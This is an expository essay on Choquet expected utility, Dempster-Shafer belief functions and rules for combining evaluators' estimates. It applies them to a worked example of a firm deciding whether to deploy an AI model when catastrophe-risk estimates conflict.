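# Choquet expected utility and catastrophic AI deployment risk under ambiguous estimates

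## The deployment decision and the tools needed to state it

Choquet expected utility (CEU) is a theory of choice for when the evidence does not settle the probabilities. Ordinary expected utility multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the products. CEU keeps the utilities but replaces the probabilities with a capacity, a measure of likelihood under which the values for an event and its opposite can add up to less than one. The economist David Schmeidler developed the theory in the 1980s, using an integral that the French mathematician Gustave Choquet had defined three decades earlier. Economists have mostly used it to explain why people avoid bets with unknown odds. An AI developer whose risk evaluations are imprecise and conflicting faces roughly that kind of bet. Whether CEU would make the developer cautious depends on details that a small numerical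 example can show.

Suppose a firm worth 120 (all amounts are in billions of dollars) must decide whether to deploy a new model. Deploying earns it 10 if no catastrophe follows (event N) and loses it 100 if one does (event C). If it doesn't deploy, it earns 0. The figures are invented, and the 100 covers only the firm's own loss, which could be far smaller than the harm to everyone else.

Suppose to begin with that everybody agrees on the probability of catastrophe, P(C) = 0.05. A firm with linear utility, which values every extra dollar equally, looks only at the mean:

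0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = +4.5

So it deploys. Now give the firm logarithmic utility of wealth, a standard way to model someone for whom each extra dollar matters less than the one before. Deployment leaves it with 130 or with 20, and its expected utility is

0.95 × ln 130 + 0.05 × ln 20 ≈ 4.774

A sure wealth of about 118.4 has the same logarithm. The firm already has 120, so its certainty equivalent for deploying, the sure change in wealth it values exactly as much as the gamble, is about −1.6. Holding back is worth 0, so the firm holds back.

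Both firms have the same beliefs about the model. They disagree only because the logarithm is concave. In log utility, the drop from 120 to 20 is about 22 times as big as the rise from 120 to 130, while in dollars it is ten times as big. This concavity already produces a kind of caution about catastrophe, without any ambiguity.

### Ellsberg's urns

The agreed 0.05 is the unrealistic part. Gilboa and Marinacci (2011), in *Ambiguity and the Bayesian Paradigm*, give a more everyday example. John, a 70-year-old smoker, looks up his ten-year risk of heart disease on five online calculators and gets 25, 27, 25, 53 and 50 percent. Gilboa and Marinacci argue that if there were good reasons for a particular number, other people should come to accept it. If there are none, it seems odd to base an important decision on it.

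The traditional answer is that John should settle on a number anyway. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage set out axioms for rational choice and proved that anyone who satisfies them acts as if maximizing expected utility under some probability. The axioms do not specify which probability, but anyone who refuses to have one violates at least one axiom. Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, challenged the axioms by describing choices in which many reasonable people violate them and do not wish to obey them.

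One of the problems uses two urns. Urn I holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown ratio, and Urn II holds 50 of each. A bettor who draws the right colour wins $100. Ellsberg reported that most people do not care which colour they bet on within either urn, but prefer to draw from Urn II whichever colour they bet on. If these choices reflected probabilities, red and black would both have to be more likely in Urn II than in Urn I, which is impossible because the two probabilities add up to one in each urn.

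His other problem needs only one urn, with 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown mix.

| Bet | Red | Black | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| II | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| III | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| IV | $0 | $100 | $100 |

People very often prefer I to II and IV to III. For an expected-utility maximizer, preferring I to II implies P(red) > P(black), and preferring IV to III implies P(black) + P(yellow) > P(red) + P(yellow). Subtracting P(yellow) from both sides of the second inequality gives P(black) > P(red), which contradicts the first, so no assignment of probabilities fits both choices. Risk aversion can't explain them either, because with only two prizes the shape of the utility function doesn't affect which bet has the higher expected utility.

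Ellsberg collected these answers informally, under what he called "absolutely nonexperimental conditions". Some people, including Paul Samuelson and Gerard Debreu, kept to the axioms. A minority preferred the unknown urn for both colours, a pattern that also fits no assignment of probabilities. Ellsberg was more interested in whether people would stand by their choices after seeing that they conflicted with the axioms. A number of them did, including Savage. Even when he had people imagine that a sample from Urn I contained two red balls and two black, they still favoured Urn II, though they were somewhat less reluctant to bet on Urn I.

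The bettor in these problems lacks a good basis for any particular estimate. Ellsberg called this ambiguity, and he tied it to the amount, type, reliability and "unanimity" of the information. Ambiguity can be high even when there is plenty of information, if opinion and evidence conflict. One of his examples was the results of research and development. A developer with many conflicting evaluations is in this position.

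### Capacities and the Choquet integral

A capacity v gives each event a number from 0 to 1. The impossible event gets 0, the certain event gets 1, and a larger event never gets less than a smaller one inside it. Additivity is missing from the list. For the three-colour urn, one capacity that works is:

- v(red) = 1/3, and v(black) = v(yellow) = 1/6
- v(red or black) = v(red or yellow) = 1/2
- v(black or yellow) = 2/3

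If $100 has utility 1 and $0 has utility 0, the Choquet expected utility of each of Ellsberg's bets equals the capacity of its winning event. This is 1/3 for bet I and 1/6 for bet II, and 1/2 for bet III and 2/3 for bet IV. People usually choose bets I and IV, which have the higher value in each pair.

The capacities of red and "not red" still add up to one because the bettor knows there are 30 red balls, but those of yellow and "not yellow" add up to only 2/3. In *Decision-foundations for properties of nonadditive measures*, Wakker (2005) describes Schmeidler's basic intuition that this shortfall represents missing information about probabilities. The conjugate capacity of yellow is one minus the capacity of "not yellow", or 1 − 1/2 = 1/2, which is three times as large as v(yellow).

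Multiplying each payoff by the capacity of its event does not give a sensible average. A sure $60, paid whatever colour comes up, would be worth 60 × (1/3 + 1/6 + 1/6) = $40. Rescaling the capacities into weights that sum to one does not help in general, as Diecidue and Wakker (2001) prove in *On the Intuition of Rank-Dependent Utility*. Suppose the weight of an event depends on that event alone and the weights always sum to one. Then, for events A and B that cannot both happen, the weight of "A or B" is one minus the weight of the rest, which equals the weight of A plus the weight of B. The weights are therefore an ordinary probability, which leaves the urn choices unexplained.

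The weight must also depend on something else, which in CEU is the outcome's rank, meaning how good it is compared with what the other events would bring. An outcome's decision weight, which multiplies its utility, is the capacity of getting that outcome or better minus the capacity of getting something strictly better. For example, if a bet pays $120 on black, $60 on red and nothing on yellow, the weight on the $60 outcome is the capacity of "black or red" minus the capacity of "black".

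| Outcome | Payoff | Capacity of this or better | Decision weight | Weight × payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | $120 | 1/6 | 1/6 | $20 |
| Red | $60 | 1/2 | 1/2 − 1/6 = 1/3 | $20 |
| Yellow | $0 | 1 | 1 − 1/2 = 1/2 | $0 |

The total, $40, is the Choquet integral of the payoffs, or the Choquet mean. If each colour had probability 1/3, the mean would be $60. In general, when events E₁, …, Eₙ lead to outcomes x₁ > … > xₙ, the weight on xⱼ is v(E₁ or … or Eⱼ) − v(E₁ or … or Eⱼ₋₁). CEU multiplies each outcome's utility by its weight and adds the results. If v is additive, each weight is the probability of its event, and CEU is expected utility.

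Gilboa (1987), in *Expected Utility with Purely Subjective Non-Additive Probabilities*, writes the same integral for any payoff X, including payoffs that can be negative:

∫₀^∞ v(X ≥ t) dt + ∫₋∞^0 [v(X ≥ t) − 1] dt

This version splits the payoff into layers. In the bet above, the bettor collects the first $60 on red or black, which contributes 60 × 1/2 = 30, and the next $60 only on black, which contributes 60 × 1/6 = 10.

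Yellow got a weight of 1/2 as the worst outcome. Swapping the payoffs on black and yellow makes yellow the best outcome and lowers its weight to 1/6. Diecidue and Wakker interpret decision weights as attention, with a pessimist giving an event more attention the worse it ranks. Capacities with this property are convex, meaning that v(A or B) + v(A and B) is at least v(A) + v(B) for all events A and B. The urn capacity is convex. When N and C are the only two events that matter, convexity requires only that v(N) + v(C) ≤ 1.

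### What Schmeidler axiomatized

The swapped bet, which pays $120 on yellow, $60 on red and nothing on black, is also worth $40. But half of each bet together pays $60 for certain, so the mixture is worth more than either bet alone. It is a hedge that removes all the ambiguity, because each bet pays $120 on the color where the other pays nothing.

Hedging of this kind violates the independence axiom of expected utility. The axiom requires that someone who prefers f to g still prefers f after both are mixed in the same proportion with a third option h. Here a bettor with linear utility prefers a sure $45 to the black bet, which is worth $40. When each is mixed half and half with the yellow bet, the black bet becomes a sure $60 and the $45 becomes a bet worth $22.50 + $20 = $42.50, so the bettor now prefers the mixture containing the black bet.

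Schmeidler (1989), in *Subjective Probability and Expected Utility without Additivity*, kept independence only where this cannot happen. Two options are comonotonic if there are no states s and t such that one option is better in s than in t while the other is better in t than in s. *Anticomonotonicity for Preference Axioms* (2023) describes comonotonic options as leaving as little room for hedging as possible. Schmeidler's axiom requires independence only when f, g and h are all comonotonic with one another. He also assumed that preferences are complete, transitive, continuous and monotonic (better outcomes in every state make a better option), and that the decision-maker is not indifferent among all options. From these assumptions he proved that the decision-maker acts as if computing expected utility with a Choquet integral, for some utility function and a unique capacity.

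His setting assumes that outcomes can be lotteries with known odds, which a developer may not have, and that mixing two options means playing such a lottery in every state. Gilboa derived the same rule without objective probabilities, starting from weakened versions of Savage's axioms. He needed other assumptions, including a set of events that can be divided as finely as one likes. The deployment calculation is the same under either derivation.

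### The weight on catastrophe

Deployment has two outcomes, so a single capacity number does all the work. The better outcome comes with N and gets the weight v(N). Catastrophe gets whatever is left:

CEU(deploy) = v(N) × u(130) + (1 − v(N)) × u(20)

The weight on catastrophe is therefore 1 − v(N), the conjugate capacity of C. It is easy to mistake v(C) for this weight, since v(C) seems to measure how likely a catastrophe is, but v(C) does not appear in the formula. For a pessimist, v(C) is smaller than 1 − v(N).

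Mistaking v(C) for the weight on catastrophe can reverse the deployment decision. Suppose v(N) = 0.90 and v(C) = 0.02. These values are placeholders, since deriving them from real evaluations requires a separate construction. With linear utility, deploying is worth 0.90 × 10 − 0.10 × 100 = −1, so the firm holds back. Using v(C) as the weight on catastrophe instead gives 0.98 × 10 − 0.02 × 100 = +7.8, so the same firm would deploy. The correct calculation adds the remaining 0.08, which the evidence assigns to neither event, to the weight on catastrophe. A developer can therefore put a heavy weight on catastrophe with hardly any evidence that one is coming, simply because its evidence of safety is thin.

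A firm with linear utility is indifferent when the weight w on catastrophe satisfies 10 × (1 − w) = 100 × w, which gives w = 10/110, or about 0.091. It deploys only if w is lower, which means v(N) must exceed about 0.909. The break-even weight for the logarithmic firm is lower, at (ln 130 − ln 120)/(ln 130 − ln 20), or about 0.043. The agreed probability of 0.05 lies between these two weights, which is why the linear firm deploys and the logarithmic firm does not.

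A developer's choice among deploying, deploying at half scale and holding back does not reveal whether it is responding to ambiguity. Holding back pays the same in both events, so it is comonotonic with deploying, and so is deploying at half scale. Diecidue and Wakker show that, within a comonotonic set, CEU coincides with expected utility computed from one fixed set of weights. A CEU firm with v(N) = 0.90 therefore makes the same choices among these options as an ordinary expected-utility firm that believes P(C) = 0.10. Telling the two firms apart requires an option that does better in C than in N. One such option is a small contract, offered to each firm while it is holding back, that pays 1 if a catastrophe happens (for example, because a rival deployed the same sort of model). With linear utility, the ordinary firm values the contract at 0.10, while the CEU firm values it at v(C) = 0.02.

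The weight 1 − v(N) may not measure only what the firm believes. Diecidue and Wakker warn that decision weights may reflect attitude as well as belief. A weight of 0.10 might reflect a belief, a decision to treat bad outcomes as especially important, or some of each.

### Two meanings of "risk-averse about catastrophe"

Risk aversion is a dislike of uncertain outcomes when the odds are known. The logarithmic firm is risk averse because it knows that P(C) is 0.05 and still turns down a gamble with a positive mean, since a loss of 100 would lower its utility so much. Ambiguity aversion is a dislike of not knowing the odds. Formal definitions differ, but Ellsberg described the basic idea when he wrote that many people, without expecting the worst, act as if the worst outcomes were somewhat more likely than their best estimates suggest. A firm with a best estimate of 0.05 and a weight of 0.10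 on catastrophe fits that description, and it also turns down the gamble, even though its utility is linear and it therefore has no risk aversion.

Somebody who calls a developer "risk-averse about catastrophe" could mean either of these things or both, since a firm can have both a concave utility function and a pessimistic capacity. The distinction affects which changes would lead a firm to deploy. If both firms were offered a deployment at half scale, to gain 5 or lose 50, the logarithmic firm would accept, with a certainty equivalent of about +1.4, because the loss would no longer take most of its wealth. The linear firm with the weight of 0.10 would value the smaller deployment at −0.5 and refuse, as it would at any scale. If new evaluations instead established that the probability of catastrophe really is 0.05, the linear firm would drop its extra weight and deploy at full scale, while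 the logarithmic firm would still refuse to, because it had believed 0.05 all along.

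## Turning conflicting evaluations into a capacity

The deployment example has so far used a placeholder, v(N) = 0.90. A real developer would have to derive that number from its evaluators' estimates, and people who estimate AI risk can disagree by a factor of 250.

### How far apart the estimates are

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* reports a gap of that size from April and May 2023. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 11 "skeptics", mostly superforecasters (generalists with good records at short-term prediction), and 11 "concerned" domain experts. Each participant estimated the probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse that lasts at least a million years. The median skeptic started at 0.001 and the median concerned participant at 0.25. After eight weeks of reading and arguing, the medians were 0.0012 and 0.20.

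Rosenberg and colleagues chose these people because they disagreed, so the gap doesn't measure how far apart experts typically are. It does show that the disagreement can persist after a lot of discussion, since the median skeptic put in 80 hours. The two groups were much closer on a broader question, whether AI will cause extinction, a large fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years. The skeptics' median was 30% and the concerned group's was 40%.

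Another widely quoted figure is 0.38%, the median superforecaster's probability that AI causes human extinction by 2100. It comes from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which brought superforecasters together with experts on existential risk (Forecasting Research Institute, *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*). The AI experts' median was 3%, and they also disagreed among themselves. Their lower quartile was 0.25% and their upper quartile 12%, according to Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024).

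Estimates from 2026 are no closer together. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts how likely it is that, by 2100, an AI-related catastrophe will kill more than 10% of people within a five-year period. The median expert gave 2% if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. In September Evan Hubinger, head of alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%. Shendruk (2026) quotes the remark to attack it in *Stop trusting the extinction math*. Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, also gave at least 10% for extinction, according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*.

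These numbers cover everything that AI might do over decades, so none of them is the P(C) that the firm needs, which concerns one model and the firm's own loss of 100. But the firm's evaluators are also estimating something that has never happened. For scale, the linear firm's break-even weight of 0.091 lies between the 2% and the 10% that the same experts gave for slow and rapid progress.

### Belief, plausibility and ignorance

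Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, suspects that some of this disagreement comes from expressing several different judgments as one number. In Lohn's example, a gambler has seen three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. A fair guess for the probability of rolling a star is 1/3, because one of the three known sides has one. But the gambler has positive evidence for only one star among the six sides, so the belief in a star is 1/6. Only two sides definitely lack a star, so its plausibility is 4/6. The gap between belief and plausibility, 3/6, is the gambler's ignorance.

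For AI risk, Lohn writes an assessment as a triplet [C, N, I] of numbers that add up to one: certainty of catastrophe, certainty of no catastrophe, and ignorance. Lohn converts a triplet to a probability by dividing C by C + N, which leaves out ignorance. An estimate of 0.25 could therefore come from [0.25, 0.75, 0], where the expert has strong evidence of safety and the plausibility of catastrophe is 0.25, or from [0.001, 0.003, 0.996], where the expert knows almost nothing and the plausibility is 0.997.

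The skeptics and the concerned group might even have the same belief in catastrophe. Lohn shows that [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] gives a probability of 0.001, while [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998] gives 0.25. In that case the groups would be disagreeing about how strong the evidence of safety is. Nobody asked the groups about this, so it is only a mathematical possibility. Lohn wants policymakers to keep asking experts for a probability, but also to ask how strong the evidence is for the catastrophe and how strong it is against it.

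These ideas come from a theory that Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed in the 1960s and 1970s. It distributes a total mass of 1 over sets of outcomes. Mass on {C} supports catastrophe, mass on {N} supports safety, and mass on {C, N} supports neither in particular. Belief in an event is the total mass on sets inside the event, and plausibility is the total mass on sets that overlap it. Belief is always a convex capacity, so a pessimistic CEU firm can use it as its v. The firm then puts a weight of 1 − v(N) on catastrophe, which is the plausibility of C.

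That weight can be far from the probability. Suppose the firm's only evaluator holds the triplet [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5]. If the firm has linear utility and uses the probability of 0.001, it values deployment at +9.9. If it uses belief as its capacity instead, it puts a weight of 0.5005 on catastrophe and values deployment at −45.1. Almost all the difference comes from the 0.5 for ignorance, which is probably the hardest of the three numbers to justify. Lohn suggests asking what fraction of the necessary information the expert knows, but it isn't clear what all the necessary information would be for an unprecedented catastrophe.

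### Combining two evaluators

Lohn's main example has two evaluators, A and B, who are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe. Lohn chose high numbers to keep the arithmetic simple. The example leaves open what the remaining 85% and 80% mean, which matters a great deal.

Suppose both evaluators are otherwise certain of safety, so that their triplets are [0.15, 0.85, 0] and [0.20, 0.80, 0]. Multiplying the masses gives:

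- both for catastrophe: 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.03
- both for safety: 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68
- conflict: 0.15 × 0.80 + 0.85 × 0.20 = 0.29

Dempster's rule discards the conflict and scales up the rest by dividing by 1 − 0.29 = 0.71. The result is 0.042 for catastrophe and 0.958 for safety. No ignorance remains, so the belief and plausibility of catastrophe are both 0.042. Yager's rule, which Ronald Yager proposed in the 1980s, turns the conflict into ignorance instead. The combined triplet is [0.03, 0.68, 0.29], so catastrophe has a belief of 0.03 and a plausibility of 0.32.

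Dempster's rule combines estimates of 15% and 20% into about 4%. Lohn notes that Bayes' theorem gives the same number, and that ignorance here works like a starting probability of one half. For someone who starts at 50%, independent estimates of 15% and 20% are both evidence of safety, so together they lower the probability below either estimate. But 50% is a strange starting point for a rare disaster. If both evaluators had started from 5% and had reached their estimates on separate evidence, each would have found evidence of danger, and Bayes' theorem would combine their estimates into about 46%. Dempster's rule does not account for the evaluators' starting point unless the firm enters it as a further piece of evidence.

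Now suppose that the evaluators have no evidence of safety and that the remainder is ignorance. Their triplets are [0.15, 0, 0.85] and [0.20, 0, 0.80]. Their evidence does not conflict, so the two rules agree. The combined ignorance is 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68, the belief in catastrophe is 0.32 and the plausibility is 1. The combined belief in catastrophe is higher than either evaluator's own because each had a little evidence of danger.

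Lohn also considers an intermediate case in which an analyst trusts each evaluator only 30%. The analyst multiplies the original masses by 0.3 and assigns the other 0.7 to ignorance, which makes the triplets [0.045, 0.255, 0.7] and [0.06, 0.24, 0.7]. There is now little conflict, and the two rules give nearly the same results. Dempster's rule gives a belief of 0.078 and a plausibility of 0.58, and Yager's gives 0.076 and 0.59.

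All of these calculations multiply the evaluators' masses, which makes sense only if their evidence is independent. If they have read the same test results and interpreted them differently, multiplying counts the results twice. Lohn recommends logarithmic pooling for this situation. With two equally weighted evaluators, it takes the square root of each product and rescales the roots to sum to one. For the pair at 30% reliability, this gives about [0.052, 0.248, 0.7]. For the pair with no ignorance, it gives catastrophe 0.174, between the two original estimates.

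One attraction of logarithmic pooling is external Bayesianity. Lohn says this means that the order in which experts are combined makes no difference. But in the statistical literature it usually means that if everybody interprets a new result in the same way, the firm can pool the estimates before or after updating them and get the same answer.

The choice among the rules therefore depends on where the evaluations came from. Dempster's rule suits reliable evaluators with separate evidence, such as one team that tests a model's behaviour and another that examines its security. Lohn suggests that Yager's rule may be better when evaluators conflict because each knows only some of the relevant facts. Pooling suits people who disagree about the same documents. The tournament forecasters were closer to this last group because they had shared their arguments for months, so it would be a mistake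 to multiply their estimates as if they were independent.

### Zadeh's objection

Lohn acknowledges that the combination rules can produce paradoxes, and cites the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh. In Zadeh's best-known example, two doctors examine a patient. One is 99% certain of meningitis and the other is 99% certain of concussion, but each gives a brain tumour 1%. Dempster's rule multiplies their beliefs, and only the tumour has a nonzero product, 0.0001, because it is the only diagnosis that both consider possible. The rule then discards the conflict of 0.9999 and scales the tumour up to a belief of 1, even though both doctors thought it very unlikely.

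Defenders of the rule reply that the absurd result comes from the inputs. Each doctor gave zero probability to the diagnosis the other favoured, so if both are completely reliable, only a tumour remains possible. Bayes' theorem gives the same answer if the three diagnoses start out equally likely. But nobody should treat real doctors as completely reliable. If the analyst trusts each of them 90% and assigns the other 10% to ignorance, the belief in a tumour falls from 1 to about 0.01, and meningitis and concussion get about 0.47 each.

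This is a good reply, but the difficulty then becomes choosing the reliability figure. Yager's rule doesn't need one. It assigns 0.0001 to the tumour and 0.9999 to ignorance, which is a sensible description of two doctors who flatly contradict each other.

Yager's rule has its own problems, including sensitivity to the order in which assessments are combined. Suppose a third evaluator joins the deployment example and assigns 15% to catastrophe and 85% to safety. If the firm multiplies all three assessments and then assigns the conflict to ignorance, the plausibility of catastrophe rises from 0.32 to 0.42, even though the third evaluator thinks catastrophe unlikely. If the firm combines A and B first and then adds the third evaluator, the plausibility falls to 0.18. Dempster's rule gives 0.008 in either order.

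### What the firm would do

The table applies these results to the firm with linear utility. The decision weight on catastrophe equals the plausibility of catastrophe if the firm uses belief as its capacity, but only the belief in catastrophe if the firm is optimistic and uses plausibility.

| Evaluators | Rule | Belief in C | Plausibility of C | Value if C gets its belief | Value if C gets its plausibility |
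|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Otherwise certain of safety | Dempster | 0.042 | 0.042 | +5.4 | +5.4 |
| Otherwise certain of safety | Yager | 0.03 | 0.32 | +6.7 | −25.2 |
| Otherwise certain of safety | Logarithmic pooling | 0.174 | 0.174 | −9.1 | −9.1 |
| Otherwise ignorant | Dempster or Yager | 0.32 | 1 | −25.2 | −100 |
| 30% reliable | Dempster | 0.078 | 0.58 | +1.4 | −54.0 |
| 30% reliable | Yager | 0.076 | 0.59 | +1.6 | −55.2 |
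| 30% reliable | Logarithmic pooling | 0.052 | 0.75 | +4.3 | −72.8 |

Under Dempster's rule, the firm deploys if its evaluators are otherwise certain of safety. Yet it would hold back if it used either evaluator's estimate alone, because deployment would be worth −6.5 on A's estimate and −12 on B's. Combining the estimates with Dempster's rule is legitimate if the evaluators really have separate evidence of safety. If they have read the same evidence, pooling their estimates instead gives −9.1 and the firm holds back, so wrongly assuming independence reverses the decision.

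The logarithmic firm is nearly indifferent under Dempster's rule. It puts a weight of about 0.0423 on catastrophe, just below its break-even weight of about 0.0428, so it deploys, with a certainty equivalent of about +0.1.

Yager's rule leaves the decision to the firm's attitude. The sum behind the −25.2 shows why. The mass of 0.68 on safety earns 10, and the 0.03 on catastrophe loses 100. The remaining 0.29 supports neither outcome, and a pessimist counts it at the worse payoff:

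0.68 × 10 − 0.03 × 100 − 0.29 × 100 = −25.2

An optimist counts the 0.29 at the better payoff and gets +6.7. Between these extremes, the firm can use a Hurwicz capacity, after the economist Leonid Hurwicz, who proposed mixing the best and worst cases. With a pessimism weight α between 0 and 1,

v(A) = α × belief in A + (1 − α) × plausibility of A

The decision weight on catastrophe is then 0.03 + 0.29α. It reaches the linear firm's break-even of 0.091 when α is about 0.21, so that firm holds back if it is more pessimistic than that. The logarithmic firm holds back once α exceeds about 0.04.

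The evidence does not determine α, so two firms with the same evaluators and the same linear utility can make opposite choices because one has an α of 0.1 and the other 0.3, even though neither has misread the evaluations.

### Taking the lowest estimate for each event

Instead of using a combination rule, a firm could set the capacity of each event to the lowest probability that any evaluator gives it. This capacity is called a lower envelope. If the numbers from evaluators A and B are ordinary probabilities, v(N) is 0.80, the lower of 0.85 and 0.80. The weight on catastrophe is then 0.20, and deploying is worth −12, the same as under the more worried evaluator's probabilities. Yager's rule gave −25.2, which is worse than either evaluator's own valuation.

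The lower envelope gives each event the lowest probability that any evaluator assigns to it. With only two possible outcomes, the resulting Choquet expected utility equals the lowest expected utility among the evaluators, but with more outcomes it can be lower. Suppose a product has two safeguards and earns 1 unit of utility for each one that holds. One evaluator thinks that both will hold or both will fail, with equal probability. The other thinks that exactly one will hold, and that it is equally likely to be either. Both evaluators expect a utility of 1, but the Choquet expected utility is 0.5, because the lower envelope gives a probability of 0.5 to at least one safeguard holding and 0 to both holding.

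| | Both hold | Only the first holds | Only the second holds | Neither holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Evaluator 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Evaluator 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

Both evaluators expect a payoff of 1. They agree that each safeguard has an even chance and disagree only about whether the two fail together. The Choquet mean under the lower envelope is nevertheless 0.5. The capacity of earning at least 1 is 0.5, from Evaluator 1, and the capacity of earning 2 is 0, from Evaluator 2:

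0.5 × 1 + 0 × 1 = 0.5

If offered a sure 0.8 instead, the firm would take it and turn down a product that both of its evaluators value at 1. The firm's valuation combines a pessimistic number from each evaluator, and no one person could consistently believe both numbers, because anyone who gives each safeguard an even chance of holding and thinks the two can never both hold must also think that at least one will.

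This capacity, however, is not convex. Let A be the event that the first safeguard holds and B the event that the second does. Then v(A) and v(B) are both 0.5, v(A or B) is 0.5, and v(A and B) is 0. Convexity requires v(A or B) + v(A and B) to be at least v(A) + v(B), but the first sum is 0.5 and the second is 1.

A different rule, maxmin expected utility, avoids the problem by keeping each evaluator's probabilities together. The firm computes expected utility once for each evaluator and takes the lowest result. Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler axiomatized this rule in 1989. In the example with two safeguards, the product's expected utility is 1 under both evaluations, so the firm prefers it to the sure 0.8.

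Choquet expected utility and maxmin give the same value when the capacity is convex and the firm applies maxmin to its core, the set of probabilities that assign every event at least the value the capacity assigns it. In the safeguard example, the core consists of the two evaluators' probabilities and all mixtures of them. Every probability in the core gives an expected payoff of 1, but without convexity the Choquet mean can fall below that. A firm with more than two relevant events should therefore check that its lower envelope is convex before using it in the Choquet integral, or use maxmin directly.

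### Whether to use such numbers at all

Some analysts would rather improve point probabilities than replace them. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) accept that nobody can list all the catastrophes AI might cause, which is a deeper problem than missing probabilities. They propose that one team write detailed scenarios and that insurance underwriters separately estimate the probability and cost of each. Terrorism insurers in the United States already do something similar. One government exercise required them to estimate their losses from a car bomb that spreads caesium-137 from a particular street corner in Atlanta. Carpenter and colleagues argue that repeating the process would produce better calibrated estimates than relying on past events, and would temper both overreaction and complacency. They support this with a mathematical model, so how well underwriters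 can price an AI catastrophe is still unknown.

Some evidence also suggests that pooling ordinary forecasts works. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the Forecasting Research Institute scored forecasts on the 38 tournament questions whose answers are now known, and found that group medians were about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasters. Lohn concedes that analysts have had much more practice with probabilities than with belief and plausibility, which might make their probabilities more accurate.

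But these were short-run questions, and accuracy on them barely correlated with people's views on long-term risk, so we can't tell from the scores whether the skeptics or the worried forecasters deserve more trust. AI also reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which superforecasters had given only a 2.3% chance and domain experts 8.6%.

Narayanan and Kapoor think that estimates of extinction risk from AI should not guide public policy. Insurers can predict car accidents from earlier accidents, and scientists can extrapolate from small asteroid impacts to large ones. There are no similar past events or reliable models for extinction from AI, so any estimate is a guess. A forecaster's good track record can't justify the guess either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know every true probability, one of whom never reports less than 1%. Under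 a standard scoring rule, it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the other is better. Shendruk similarly complains that Hubinger's 10% estimate sounds scientific but has no data behind it.

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who worry about AI are more likely to work on it or forecast it. That is plausible, but there is also reason to suspect that the estimates are too low. The superforecasters, who gave the low estimates, underestimated AI progress the most, and the experts surveyed in 2026 thought rapid progress would make a catastrophe by 2100 five times as likely as slow progress would.

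Replacing probabilities with triplets doesn't answer the objection, since the numbers in a triplet are guesses too. Lohn acknowledges this and tells policymakers to be equally skeptical of probabilities and triplets. However, a triplet also lets experts record how little they know.

Narayanan and Kapoor make an exception for companies, which they think may find such forecasts helpful in private decisions. The exception fits the running example because the loss of 100 is the firm's own. It would fit less well if most of the harm fell on other people, who could reasonably ask the firm to justify its guess.

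With linear utility, the firm only has to judge whether its evidence of safety is strong enough to put v(N) above 0.909, so it does not need a precise estimate. If it uses belief as its capacity, the only combination in the table that exceeds this threshold is Dempster's rule applied to evaluators with no ignorance. A firm that decides this way puts the burden of evidence on those who say the model is safe, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor, writing about governments, put it on those who want to restrict AI.

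## Jensen's inequality for the Choquet integral

The firm that deploys only if v(N) is above 0.909 has linear utility. With concave utility, it would need stronger evidence of safety. Jensen's inequality, published in 1906, links concave utility to caution for ordinary probabilities. A version also holds for the Choquet integral, but it guarantees less than one might expect.

### The ordinary inequality

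A function is concave if a straight line between two points on its graph never rises above the graph. If u is concave and X is an uncertain amount of money with known odds, Jensen's inequality is

E[u(X)] ≤ u(E[X])

The left side is the expected utility of the gamble, and the right side is the utility of receiving its mean for certain. Someone with concave utility therefore never prefers a gamble to its mean. Conversely, anyone whose utility is not concave prefers some gamble to its mean. Li, Wang and Yick, in *Capacity Aversion*, call the inequality the basic tool for studying risk aversion because it makes being risk averse equivalent to having concave utility.

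At the agreed P(C) of 0.05, deployment has a mean of +4.5, but the logarithmic firm's certainty equivalent is about −1.6, or about 6.1 below the mean.

### The Choquet version and its proof

Now let v be any capacity, and let m be the Choquet mean of X. For every increasing concave u,

Choquet integral of u(X) ≤ u(m)

The proof needs three properties of the Choquet integral. Raising payoffs never lowers the integral (monotonicity), multiplying every payoff by a positive number multiplies the integral by that number (scaling), and adding a constant to every payoff adds that constant to the integral (translation).

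Draw the tangent line to u at m. Because u is concave, its graph never rises above the line:

u(x) ≤ u(m) + b(x − m)

The slope b is nonnegative because u is increasing. If u has a kink at m, we can use any line that touches the graph there and stays above it. By monotonicity, the integral of u(X) is at most the integral of u(m) + b(X − m). By scaling and translation, the second integral is u(m) + b(m − m) = u(m).

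With v(N) = 0.90, the Choquet mean of the logarithmic firm's final wealth is 0.90 × 130 + 0.10 × 20 = 119.

| | Wealth 130 (N) | Wealth 20 (C) | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision weight | 0.90 | 0.10 | |
| Logarithm | 4.868 | 2.996 | 4.680 |
| Tangent line at 119 | 4.872 | 3.947 | 4.779 |

The Choquet integral of the tangent line equals ln 119, as the proof requires. The Choquet integral of the logarithm corresponds to a sure wealth of 107.8, so the firm values deployment at −12.2. With linear utility and the same capacity, it would value deployment at −1.

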